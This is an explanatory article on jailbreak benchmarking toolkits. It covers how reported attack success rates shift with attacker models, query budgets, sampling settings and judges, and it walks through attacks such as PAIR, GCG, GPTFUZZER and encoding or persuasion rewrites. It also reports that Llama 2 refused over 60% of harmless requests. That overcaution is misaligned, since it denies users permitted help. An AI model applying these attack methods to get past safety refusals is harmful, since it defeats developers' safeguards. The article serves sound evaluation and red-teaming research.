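# Jailbreak benchmarking frameworks: how attack comparisons depend on the attacker model, default settings and judge

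## What a jailbreak success rate counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. To test a jailbreak method, researchers run it on a list of such requests and report the share that the model answers, called the attack success rate (ASR). This rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on which requests the researchers chose, how many tries they allowed and what they accepted as an answer. Papers differ a great deal on all three of these choices. Jailbreak benchmarking frameworks are toolkits that run many attacks under one set of choices, to make the rates comparable.

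### Refusal training and the three roles

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and can then produce much that its developer would rather not release. Developers then train it further, often on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, describe the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Some companies also filter the model's inputs or outputs, so a test of their commercial service measures the model and the filter together. Mazeika and colleagues had this problem with the Claude and Gemini models of the time, whose filters they could not switch off.

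An automated attack can involve three roles. The target model is the one under attack, the attacker model (if there is one) writes or revises the inputs, and the judge decides whether a response counts as a success. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) built their attack PAIR around these roles in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, and *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit with a separate setting for each.

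To see how a PAIR run works, suppose a bookseller trains a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a tester sets the goal "name the murderer".

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a first prompt. The target declines, and the judge returns 0.
2. The attacker model gets back its prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a second prompt. The target sees this one fresh, with no record of the first. It replies with a cheerful plot summary that names nobody.
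3. A judge that only looks for phrases of refusal now returns 1, and the run ends as a success. A judge that checks for the murderer's name returns 0, so the attacker model tries a third time, and the target gives up the name.

With a limit of two prompts, one judge would have recorded a success and the other a failure, from exactly the same replies.

### The attacks

Attacks differ mainly in how they get from the goal to the prompt.

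| Type | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template or encoding | DeepInception | Wraps the goal in a story with several nested layers |
| | In-context attack (ICA) | Places sample harmful questions, with answers, ahead of the goal |
| | Translation | Puts the goal into a language that is rare in training data, then translates the reply back |
| Gradient or genetic search | GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Searches for a string of tokens (word fragments) to append to the goal, so that the target becomes likelier to open with agreement |
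| | AutoDAN | Starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves variants with a genetic algorithm |
| Rewriting by a language model | PAIR | An attacker model revises the prompt after each failure |
| | TAP | An attacker model explores a branching tree of prompts |
| | PAP | An attacker model rewrites the goal using techniques of persuasion |
| | Rewriting | The target model itself rephrases the goal, several times over |
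| Multi-turn conversation | Crescendo | Opens with harmless questions and moves towards the goal over several turns |

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these except TAP and Crescendo. Its targets included Vicuna and Llama 2, small open models from 2023 that are outdated but still appear throughout this literature.

The attacks have different requirements. GCG needs the target's gradients, so to attack a closed model, a researcher has to run the search on open models, and the resulting suffix may not work on the closed one. PAIR needs only enough access to the target to send prompts and read replies. DeepInception, ICA and GCG use no attacker model, so the choice of attacker model does not affect their results.

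### The requests

Each harmful request in a test set is a goal. Many early results use AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced alongside GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its main part contains 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after merging rephrasings. An attack's success on a common theme is therefore counted many times. Chao and colleagues selected a subset of 50 with fewer duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues were still using it in October 2026.

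HarmBench has 510 requests: 200 are plain instructions like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and the other 410 for testing. They also tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. In a small check, one of them spent ten minutes with a search engine on samples of 20 requests, and found answers for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of the HarmBench requests that came with context.

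The mix of goals alone affects the success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that, averaged over their attacks and open models, success was clearly higher on requests with context than on plain ones, and much lower on copyright requests. Part of the copyright gap comes from the scoring, because a copyright request counts as a success only if the protected text appears, while a clear attempt is enough for other requests.

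### Goals, responses and attempts

Take n goals, q₁ to qₙ. The target produces up to K responses to each, and yᵢₜ is its response to goal qᵢ on attempt t. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual definition, in the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, is

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ Kᵢ ]

1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Kᵢ is the number of attempts on goal i, which is less than K if the attack stops early. The formula gives a one-shot ASR when K is 1 and a best-of-K ASR when K is larger. In a best-of-K ASR, one passing response is enough to count the goal as broken.

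The usual jailbreak success rate is a share of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. The two are easy to confuse because some benchmarks do count attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, score single responses. Across eight open-weight models, they found that 11.08% of responses to plain requests broke their safety standard, compared with 18.65% of responses to the same requests under attack.

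Counting successes by goal and counting them by response can give very different rates. Suppose an attack draws ten responses for each of 100 goals. If one response passes for each of 60 goals and none pass for the other 40, the rate over goals is 60% and the rate over responses is 6%. If all ten pass for 6 goals and none pass for the rest, both rates are 6%. Chao and colleagues report 88% for PAIR on Vicuna-13B, which is a share of 100 goals with up to 90 prompts for each. A reader would learn almost nothing from comparing that figure with the 18.65%.

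Zou and colleagues report both one-shot and best-of-K figures for GPT-3.5 on 388 goals. The best suffix from a single run of their search broke 47.4% of the goals, and three suffixes joined into one broke 79.6%. When they tried the three short suffixes and the long one in turn, and counted a goal as broken if any of the four worked, the figure was 86.6%. They label these figures clearly, but another difference in the same results is easier to miss. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they turned off random sampling and took one reply per prompt. For PaLM-2, a Google model, they left random sampling on, drew eight replies and counted the prompt as successful if any of the eight succeeded. The suffix that broke 47.4% of the goals on GPT-3.5 broke 29.1% on GPT-4 and 36.1% on PaLM-2, and it is hard to say how much of the gap between GPT-4 and PaLM-2 comes from drawing eight replies instead of one.

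Chouldechova and colleagues trace a much larger mismatch in another 2023 paper, by Huang and others, which reported 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. The GCG figure rests on one response per goal. The new method drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the one to submit to the judge. The new method may still be the better one, but these two numbers cannot settle it. (Chouldechova and colleagues call the best-of-K rate "Top-1", a label that other papers use for other things.)

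### What repetition does to the rate

Suppose each response to a goal passes the judge with the same probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p. All K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one passes, then, with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues work this through for p = 0.01. The chance of at least one success is about 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, although the attack is no better per attempt. These budgets are realistic. PAIR's standard setting of 30 parallel searches with three rounds each allows 90 prompts, and 400 is close to the 392 responses in the Huang comparison.

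I would not conclude that best-of-K rates are illegitimate.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, so a single refusal in a test gives little idea of what happens on the hundredth try. Success rates are hard to compare when one attack was given many tries and the other only a few.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of most attacks. PAIR's attempts are dependent by design, since each new prompt depends on how the last one failed. Attempts can also be dependent because they are nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attack sent the same encoded prompt a hundred times to a target with random sampling turned off and a fixed seed. The replies differed only through small irregularities in how the server batched its work, so the hundred draws were effectively one attempt. Every saved reply was genuine, and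 nothing looked wrong on inspection. The paper recommends a simple check, which is to divide the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of draws. In its main experiments, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

When goals differ in difficulty, putting their average p into the formula overstates the best-of-K rate. Suppose half the goals have p = 0.02 and attacks on the other half never succeed. The average one-shot rate is still 1%, but the best-of-90 rate is about 42% instead of 60%, and the best-of-400 rate is about 50% instead of 98%.

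Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against records of repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts, with targets that included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. Results for individual prompts followed the formula, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank only as a power of K, far more slowly than for any single prompt. They attribute this to a small group of prompts with tiny success probabilities, which keep the average down long after the easy prompts have succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the budget, leaving no such group. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law. On either account, converting a published one-shot average into a best-of-K rate requires the results for each goal.

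### Why the results from 2023 did not line up

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers on automated attacks, most of them from 2023, and found at least nine evaluation setups. The GCG paper used AdvBench and searched responses for set phrases. The first PAIR experiments used 50 AdvBench requests and a GPT-4 judge. The PAP paper used 42 requests of its own and a GPT-4 judge that was not given the description of the behaviour it was grading. Another group scored responses to 40 requests by hand.

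The targets and budgets varied as well. Chao and colleagues reported that GCG used around 256,000 queries per goal, while PAIR was limited to 90. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 goals on Vicuna-7B. When Chao and colleagues later ran it on Vicuna-13B, with a different set of 100 goals and a different judge, it succeeded on 56%. Because the model, goals and judge all differed, we can't tell from these two figures which change lowered the success rate.

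Zhou and colleagues similarly said they built EasyJailbreak because earlier papers had tested their attacks on different data and targets. Common toolkits have not eliminated the problem. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues still found published rates hard to compare across benchmarks, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that even the widely used judges use different definitions of success.

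## How EasyJailbreak builds and compares attacks

EasyJailbreak, which a team from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in March 2024, was an early attempt to make attacks comparable through shared code. Zhou and colleagues broke published attacks down into operations that many of them share: picking a prompt, changing it, sometimes discarding the weaker versions, sending the rest to the target and checking the replies. The toolkit has interchangeable parts for these operations. A researcher can build a new attack from the parts or run a recipe, the toolkit's ready-made version of a published attack.

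### From requests to report

The user starts by supplying the goals, the models and, for some attacks, a set of seeds. A seed is an initial prompt template with a gap for the goal. One model may fill more than one of the three roles. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. The Selector picks the most promising prompts from those available.
2. The Mutator changes them.
3. The Constraint discards versions that are likely to fail.
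4. The target model replies to the prompts that remain.
5. The Evaluator judges the replies, and its scores go back to the Selector for the next round.

When the loop stops, the user gets a report with the success rate and, for every goal, the prompts, the replies and the verdicts.

A Mutator can be a fixed rule such as an encoding, a search guided by the gradients of an open model, or a language model that rewords the text. A Constraint might drop prompts that have gone off topic. Evaluators range from rules that match set phrases to trained classifiers and language models, which return either a verdict or a score from 0 to 9.

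The EasyJailbreak documentation lists three uses for an Evaluator's result: updating the attack, stopping it early and measuring its success. An in-loop judge steers or stops an attack while it runs, and a final judge scores the saved responses afterwards.

Most recipes use only some of the four parts. The in-context attack (ICA), for example, has only an Evaluator. In the paper's list of twelve recipes, only TAP and ReNeLLM (an attack that rewords a goal and nests it in an innocent-looking task) use all four. However, the toolkit's README, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms has copied, shows ReNeLLM with no Selector.

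### PAIR and GPTFUZZER in the same loop

PAIR uses two of the four components, the Mutator and the Evaluator. In the Mutator step, the attacker model revises the prompt, and the Evaluator is a language model that scores the reply. PAIR has no Constraint, and it has no Selector because each search continues from its own last prompt. Every goal starts from scratch, so a prompt that works on one goal isn't reused for the next.

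*GPTFUZZER* (2023) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until one breaks it. The attack starts with a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates. The Selector picks a template, and ChatGPT, acting as the attacker model, shortens it, extends it, rephrases it, merges it with another or writes a new one in the same style. The new template goes to the target with the goal filled in. A classifier trained on replies the researchers labelled by hand then labels the target's reply as a success or a failure. If the reply is a success, the new template joins the pool.

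In PAIR, then, the judge's score is something for the attacker model to read. In GPTFUZZER it mainly decides which templates get further attention. One of the available Selectors ranks each template by

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, which comes from the judge. N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the Selector has picked this template, and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours templates the Selector has rarely picked.

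Suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 rounds. A template with 20 tries and an average reward of 0.5 scores about 1.16, while one with a single failed try scores about 2.15, so the Selector picks the second next. If the judge had wrongly counted that one reply as a successful jailbreak, the template would have scored about 3.15, and the search would probably spend several more rounds on a template that doesn't work. An in-loop judge's mistakes therefore affect which prompts are sent to the target, and a more accurate final judge can't correct for that.

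GPTFUZZER's standard Selector extends this rule to a family tree of templates. In tests on Llama 2 7B that allowed 50,000 queries across 100 questions, the best single template succeeded on 60% of the questions with the standard Selector, 37% with random selection and 29% when the attack took the templates in turn. With only one rewriting operation available, the 60% figure fell to between 23% and 47%, depending on the operation.

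EasyJailbreak's GPTFUZZER recipe lists five Selectors, and Zhou and colleagues do not name the one they used in their benchmark. The recipe also differs slightly from the original, with 76 seeds by default instead of 77 and rewriting operations that include translation and a change of style. The choice of Selector clearly could affect the benchmark results, though one missing seed probably would not affect them much.

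### The 2024 benchmark

Zhou and colleagues ran 11 recipes on two closed OpenAI models and eight small open models. The goals came from AdvBench, and each recipe's settings followed the paper that introduced the attack. The paper gives the number of supported attacks as 11 in some places and 12 in others. TAP is in the list of recipes but not in the benchmark.

EasyJailbreak used GPT-4-turbo as its final judge, which had come closest to human labels among the five judges it compared. The judge's instructions came from GPTFUZZER, which counts a reply as a success if it supplies the forbidden content, even with a warning.

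The table gives the success rates for six of the targets, and each attack's average over all ten.

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 72% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 73% | 95% | 80% |
| JailBroken | 58% | 100% | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| MultiLingual | 63% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
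| AutoDAN | 2% | 45% | 51% | 72% | 97% | 98% | 75% |
| Cipher | 75% | 80% | 61% | 90% | 76% | 97% | 74% |
| ReNeLLM | 38% | 87% | 31% | 69% | 87% | 90% | 70% |
| GPTFUZZER | 0% | 35% | 31% | 41% | 94% | 99% | 65% |
| PAIR | 20% | 19% | 27% | 13% | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| GCG | 0% | 12% | 46% | 46% | 94% | 82% | 47% |
| DeepInception | 35% | 66% | 8% | 0% | 17% | 40% | 32% |
| ICA | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% | 75% | 32% |
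| Average | 33% | 57% | 31% | 37% | 83% | 88% | 63% |

CodeChameleon and Cipher disguise the goal with an encoding. JailBroken is a collection of encodings and instructions from a 2023 paper, and MultiLingual is the translation attack.

Newer models replaced all of these targets long ago, so the rates are weak evidence about any system in use today. They still illustrate what we can learn from putting results in a common table.

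How the attacks rank depends heavily on the target model. GPTFUZZER succeeded on 94% of the goals against Vicuna-13B and on none against GPT-4. DeepInception did better against GPT-3.5 than against any of the open models, though it ties for last place overall. Because the results vary so much, an average over attacks depends a good deal on which attacks it includes.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a larger model is not necessarily safer, because the 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna had slightly higher average attack success rates than the 7B versions. The evidence from Llama 2 is very weak. The larger model did worse against four attacks, better against five and the same against two. Without ReNeLLM and Cipher, it would average 27.0% and the smaller model 27.9%.

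A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the target refused, either. The target may not have understood the request. The MultiLingual attack succeeded on 2% and 0% of the goals against the two Llama 2 models, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak command of languages other than English.

Mistral-7B is at the other end of the table, at 88%. The table has no column for requests without an attack, so it is hard to tell how many of those goals Mistral would have answered anyway.

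Zhou and colleagues also reported that the two closed models were safer than the open ones, with average attack success rates of 45% and 66%. (Averaging the cells of their table gives 67% for the open models.) Some of this gap may come from differences in access, because GCG can attack a closed model only with suffixes found on an open one.

### What was uniform and what was not

The benchmark used the same requests and the same final judge for every attack, but the attacks did not share an in-loop judge or a search budget. The next table lists each recipe's in-loop judge, from the paper, and the number of tries the code allows by default. Most of these limits come from the recipe documentation, EasyJailbreak's *Attacker Module*.

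| Recipe | Its own judge | Default limits or variants |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Score from a language model | 5 searches of 5 rounds |
| GPTFUZZER | Trained classifier | 100 queries, 100 rounds |
| ReNeLLM | Verdict from a language model | 20 rounds of rewriting |
| AutoDAN | Pattern matching | 100 steps |
| GCG | Match with a set opening | 500 rounds of 512 candidates |
| ICA | Pattern matching | 5 sample exchanges |
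| JailBroken | Verdict from a language model | 29 variants |
| Cipher | Verdict from a language model | 4 ciphers |
| MultiLingual | Verdict from a language model | 9 languages |
| CodeChameleon | Score from a language model | 4 encodings |
| DeepInception | Verdict from a language model | No search |

The in-loop judge matters most where it can end a search. In the bookseller example, the weaker judge ended the run at the plot summary, before the attack sent the target the prompt that would have worked. A good final judge would mark that summary as a failure.

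An attack with a lenient in-loop judge can therefore stop early and get a low final score with plenty of budget left. This can happen with GCG's recipe, because its judge checks only whether the reply starts with a set phrase of agreement, and a model can start with "Sure" and then provide nothing useful. An overly strict in-loop judge instead keeps the attack running after it has succeeded.

The attacks' budgets are hard to express in a common unit. GCG's defaults allow 256,000 candidate suffixes per goal and PAIR's allow 25 prompts, but scoring a suffix on an open model takes much less work than writing a prompt, reading a full reply and judging it. Zhou and colleagues report that the five attacks that search for a prompt (GPTFUZZER, PAIR, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN and GCG) took about 764 hours on Llama 2 7B and 804 hours on Llama 2 13B. Attacks that used a fixed handwritten prompt took the least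 time.

Some attacks without a search also get several tries. JailBroken has 29 variants, and the paper gives no formula for combining their results. JailBroken scores 100% on several targets, which suggests that one working variant was enough to count a goal as broken, since otherwise every variant would have had to work on practically every goal. If so, its score is a best-of-29 rate, while DeepInception's score in the same table may come from a single prompt per goal.

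### Which settings produced the rates

Taking the settings from the source papers doesn't fully specify an attack, because the papers often contain more than one setting. *GPTFUZZER*, for example, uses three query budgets. It allows up to 500 queries per question when attacking one question at a time, 50,000 queries for 100 questions when searching for templates that work on many questions, and 80,000 queries when searching for templates that also carry over to other models.

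The first of these experiments counted the questions that the attack eventually broke, while the other two reported how many questions the best template, or the best five, could break. Zhou and colleagues do not state which of these measures their GPTFUZZER column uses.

PAIR has the same problem on a smaller scale. The first PAIR experiments allowed up to 60 prompts per goal and later ones 90, while EasyJailbreak's code allows 25. As a rough guide, if each prompt had a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 60% with 90 prompts, 45% with 60 and 22% with 25.

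By default, EasyJailbreak also leaves random sampling on in the target, while the first PAIR experiments turned it off. PAIR's original judge scored replies from 1 to 10 and accepted only a 10, but EasyJailbreak's default scoring judge uses a scale from 0 to 9.

The benchmark may not have run with 25 prompts, because the team may well have overridden the defaults and the code kept changing until at least March 2025, a year after the paper. The defaults still matter to anyone who installs the toolkit, runs PAIR unchanged and reports the result as "PAIR". The documentation also does not make clear whether GPTFUZZER's default limit of 100 queries applies to one goal or to the whole run. In GPTFUZZER's many-question experiments, trying a single template on all 100 questions used 100 queries.

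The largest gap in the benchmark's description is the attacker model, which neither the setup section nor the appendix names. PAIR and GPTFUZZER both require the user to supply one, so readers cannot assume a default was used.

The usage examples illustrate how to call the code, and nothing ties them to the published rates, so they don't show which attacker model produced those rates. In the paper's example of a PAIR run, GPT-4 is both attacker model and judge, and the target is Vicuna-13B. In the README's example, Vicuna-13B is the attacker model, and GPT-4 is both target and judge. In GCG's recipe, the "attack model" setting refers to the open model that supplies the gradients, so a single entry for "attacker model" in a description of the benchmark would not have been enough.

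### Two versions of the results

The paper gives its overall average as 60% in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but 63% in the results section. The table's 110 cells average 62.8%, which matches the 63% figure. The 60% could be a loose rounding or a leftover from an earlier draft.

The results table on the toolkit's project page, EasyJailbreak's *An easy-to-use Python framework to generate adversarial jailbreak prompts*, shows a larger discrepancy. It lists GPTFUZZER's rate on GPT-3.5 as 86%, compared with 35% in the paper. The table also lists JailBroken twice, omits CodeChameleon and lacks a cell in some rows, so a number may be in the wrong column.

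The page's other figures rule this out. Those on either side, 87% for ReNeLLM and 0% for ICA, match the paper. The page gives an average of 61.1% for GPT-3.5, which is what its figures produce when the 86% is included and JailBroken is counted once. With 35% instead of 86%, the average would be 55.4%.

GPTFUZZER's figures on the project page equal or exceed the paper's for all ten targets, and they average 77% instead of 65%. Random variation between runs would normally lower some figures as well as raise others. A larger budget, a more lenient judge or a better attacker model could account for the increase, but neither source explains it.

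The two tables also differ on which attack is stronger against Llama 2 7B. The project page lists PAIR at 52% and AutoDAN at 25%, while the paper lists PAIR at 27% and AutoDAN at 51%. The figures are nearly reversed, so someone may have swapped two cells in one of the tables.

AutoDAN's average is 89% on the project page and 75% in the paper, mainly because the page's average leaves out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B. The paper's figures for the remaining seven targets average 90%.

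### What the common table supports

EasyJailbreak removed two of the differences that had made the 2023 papers hard to compare, because it tests every attack on the same goals and scores the results with the same final judge. EasyJailbreak also published the outputs of the 11 attacks on the 10 models, so other researchers should be able to score the same responses with another judge without repeating some 1,500 hours of attacks on the Llama 2 models.

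Using the source papers' settings also makes some sense. An attack's designers presumably chose a budget that suits it, and a uniform limit such as 50 prompts would be meaningless for GCG and restrictive for GPTFUZZER. The table is a reasonable guide to what the published attacks can do to a model, more or less as released. It is much weaker evidence that one method is better than another, because each ran with its own paper's budget. GPTFUZZER's average of 65% might easily fall below PAIR's 63% if both had the same number of queries and the same attacker model.

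Even with identical settings, results could differ because of how each attack is coded. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyJailbreak as one of several frameworks where engineers add every attack by hand, so the quality of a recipe depends on how well they understood the attack's original paper. The system it introduces uses AI agents to write the recipes.

In one experiment, the agents rebuilt five attacks twice, first from the paper alone and then with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one multi-turn attack, access to the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to low-level choices, such as implicit defaults, that appear in the code but not in the papers.

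EasyJailbreak's team could consult the original code for many of its recipes, so gaps this large are unlikely to occur throughout the table. But the team knew some attacks better than others. Six of the nine researchers who created CodeChameleon, the attack with the highest average, also worked on EasyJailbreak. CodeChameleon may be the strongest of the 11 attacks, but it is also the one the team was best placed to implement exactly as its designers intended.

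## What other frameworks hold fixed

EasyJailbreak's benchmark used the same requests and final judge for every attack, but each attack kept its own search budget and in-loop judge. Other frameworks differ in which of these choices they hold fixed. HarmBench appeared in February 2024, a month before EasyJailbreak, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed in April with a public leaderboard. Later toolkits are mostly larger. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combine attacks with defences, and *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that use images.

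The table lists the settings each framework fixes, either in its software or in its published benchmark. "User's choice" means the software leaves the setting to the user, and a dash means the setting has no confirmed value.

| Framework | Requests | Target's replies | Attacker model | Search budget | Final judge | Stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | AdvBench | Random sampling on by default | User's choice | Source papers' settings | GPT-4-turbo | Outputs of 11 attacks on 10 models |
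| HarmBench | 510 of its own | No random sampling, 512 tokens | Mixtral 8x7B replaces closed models | Set for each attack | Trained classifier; text matching for copyright | Attack prompts |
| JailbreakBench | 100, about half of them new | No random sampling, 150 tokens | Any | No limit, but queries counted | Llama 3 70B | Prompts, responses and verdicts |
| AISafetyLab | 50 from HarmBench | — | User's choice | User's choice | Llama Guard 3 | Responses from each run |
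| TeleAI-Safety | 342 from four earlier sets | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | 19 judges | Log of each run |
| OpenRT | HarmBench's plain requests | — | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Set for each attack | GPT-4o-mini | Full log of each attack |

### HarmBench

HarmBench splits a test into three stages. An attack generates prompts for every request, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores the saved answers. The requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models, 24 of them open. Some of the attacks are variants of one another, including three versions of GCG.

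They also sent each request to the models unaltered, which EasyJailbreak's benchmark did not do. A Mistral 7B model answered 46% of the unaltered requests, and PAIR raised that to 61%. Zephyr 7B, which its developers tuned for helpfulness and not for refusal, answered 83% of the unaltered requests but only 70% after PAIR had rewritten them. Without the 83% baseline, the 70% would look impressive in a table. Presumably some rewritten prompts had drifted from the original request.

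The larger set of models also gives better evidence on the effect of model size. Zhou and colleagues concluded from two pairs of models that larger models are not necessarily safer. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from 7 to 70 billion parameters across six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. The exception was copyright requests, where success rates rose for the largest models. Smaller models may be unable to reproduce the protected text.

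Researchers usually cut off a target model's reply after a set number of tokens, but early papers used different limits, so their success rates may not be directly comparable. HarmBench varied the limit while keeping the attacks and models the same, and the success rate changed by up to 30% when replies were scored by searching for set phrases.

They do not explain the mechanism, but it could work like this. Suppose the bookseller's chatbot begins with a paragraph about the novel and then apologises that it can't reveal the ending. If the length limit cuts the reply off after the first paragraph, a judge that looks for phrases of refusal finds none and records a success. With a longer limit, the judge finds the apology. A judge that looks for the murderer's name could instead wrongly record a failure, because a short limit might cut off a reply just before the name.

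HarmBench therefore lets every target model generate 512 tokens, a limit Mazeika and colleagues chose so that the success rate would stabilize. JailbreakBench allows 150 by default. The 30% figure applies to phrase matching, so it doesn't estimate the gap between these two benchmarks, which both use language models as judges.

To build their judge, Mazeika and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts matched the labels well. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to copy GPT-4. In each round, both models scored thousands of new responses, and the cases on which they disagreed became training examples. After 15 rounds, Llama 2 13B agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with PAIR's judging instructions and 69.9% for the phrase list from the GCG paper.

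The 93.2% is probably somewhat too high, since the team had used the same 600 responses to adjust GPT-4's instructions. Still, a trained classifier has a practical advantage over GPT-4. Anyone can download it and get the same verdicts years later, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

HarmBench also forbids attacks from using the final judge during their search, since an attack could learn to exploit its mistakes. It supplies a second classifier for attacks to use instead, trained from a different base model. Mazeika and colleagues found that the final judge made 41 errors on 600 labelled responses and the second classifier made 51, with 26 in common. If the errors were independent, only three or four would be shared. An attack that learns to fool the second classifier may therefore well fool the final judge too, although Mazeika and colleagues considered the two distinct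 enough.

### JailbreakBench

All six researchers behind PAIR also worked on JailbreakBench. The benchmark has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are new, 27 come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and 18 come from AdvBench.

Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2's low attack success rates in this literature therefore come partly from refusing requests that only sound suspicious. Readers can't tell this over-refusal from good judgement if they see only success rates on harmful requests.

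The main addition is a public archive of each attack's prompts, settings and number of queries, along with the target's responses and the judge's verdicts. Other researchers can score the responses with a new judge, as they can with EasyJailbreak's published outputs, or send the saved prompts to a new target.

Saved responses stay useful longer than saved prompts. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% after they released the archive, probably because of safety patches. A researcher who later sent the old prompts to those models would be testing changed models under the same names.

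JailbreakBench also specifies what an attacker may do. Each leaderboard entry shows whether the attack had access to the target's internals, could only send prompts, or reused prompts developed on another model. Attackers may not change the target's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or write the opening words of its reply, which Chao and colleagues acknowledge is a restriction. OpenRT includes an attack that writes those opening words, so a model with an attack success rate of 0% in JailbreakBench could still be vulnerable to attacks that OpenRT covers.

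To choose a final judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses and agreed about 95% of the time. The team then compared six candidate judges' labels with the majority label.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures wrongly passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
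| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 performed almost equally well as judges, and Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its weights are public. They had to write new instructions for it because it often refused to judge when given PAIR's. As in HarmBench, attacks may not use the final judge during their search.

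The HarmBench classifier's agreement fell from 93.2% in its own test to 78.3% here. Many of its errors were on the harmless examples, which Chao and colleagues added to see whether a judge would mistake them for jailbreaks. Jailbreak benchmarks don't normally contain such requests, so the classifier probably does better than 78.3% in its intended use.

### Common settings or the authors' own

Common settings make experiments easier to repeat and can make them much cheaper, but the settings may not suit every attack. Several attacks in HarmBench originally used closed models to write or score prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced those models with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and acknowledged that this could weaken the attacks.

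Their results for TAP give a rough idea of how much this lowers the success rate. The ordinary version used Mixtral as both attacker model and in-loop judge, and searched for prompts against each target. It succeeded on 36.4% of the text requests against GPT-4 Turbo. Another version kept Mixtral as the attacker model but searched only once, with GPT-4 as both target and in-loop judge, and reused the resulting prompts on every model. It succeeded on 58.5% against GPT-4 Turbo.

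Surprisingly, reused prompts did much better than prompts written for the target, and the weaker in-loop judge is a plausible reason. But the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the target during the search also differed. On Claude 1, the reused prompts did worse (1.5% against 7.0%). Still, someone who saw only the ordinary version's results could seriously underestimate TAP on OpenAI's models.

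HarmBench's treatment of PAP, the persuasion attack, raises a similar problem. PAP's creators had not released the model they trained to rewrite requests, so HarmBench prompts an ordinary model to do it. PAP rewrites each request five times, once for each of five persuasion techniques. HarmBench counts the share of prompts that succeed, so PAP gets one fifth of a success if only one version works. A best-of-5 rate would count that as a full success.

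PAP averaged 16.6% across HarmBench's text models, compared with about 25% for unaltered requests. This doesn't show that persuasion makes a target safer.

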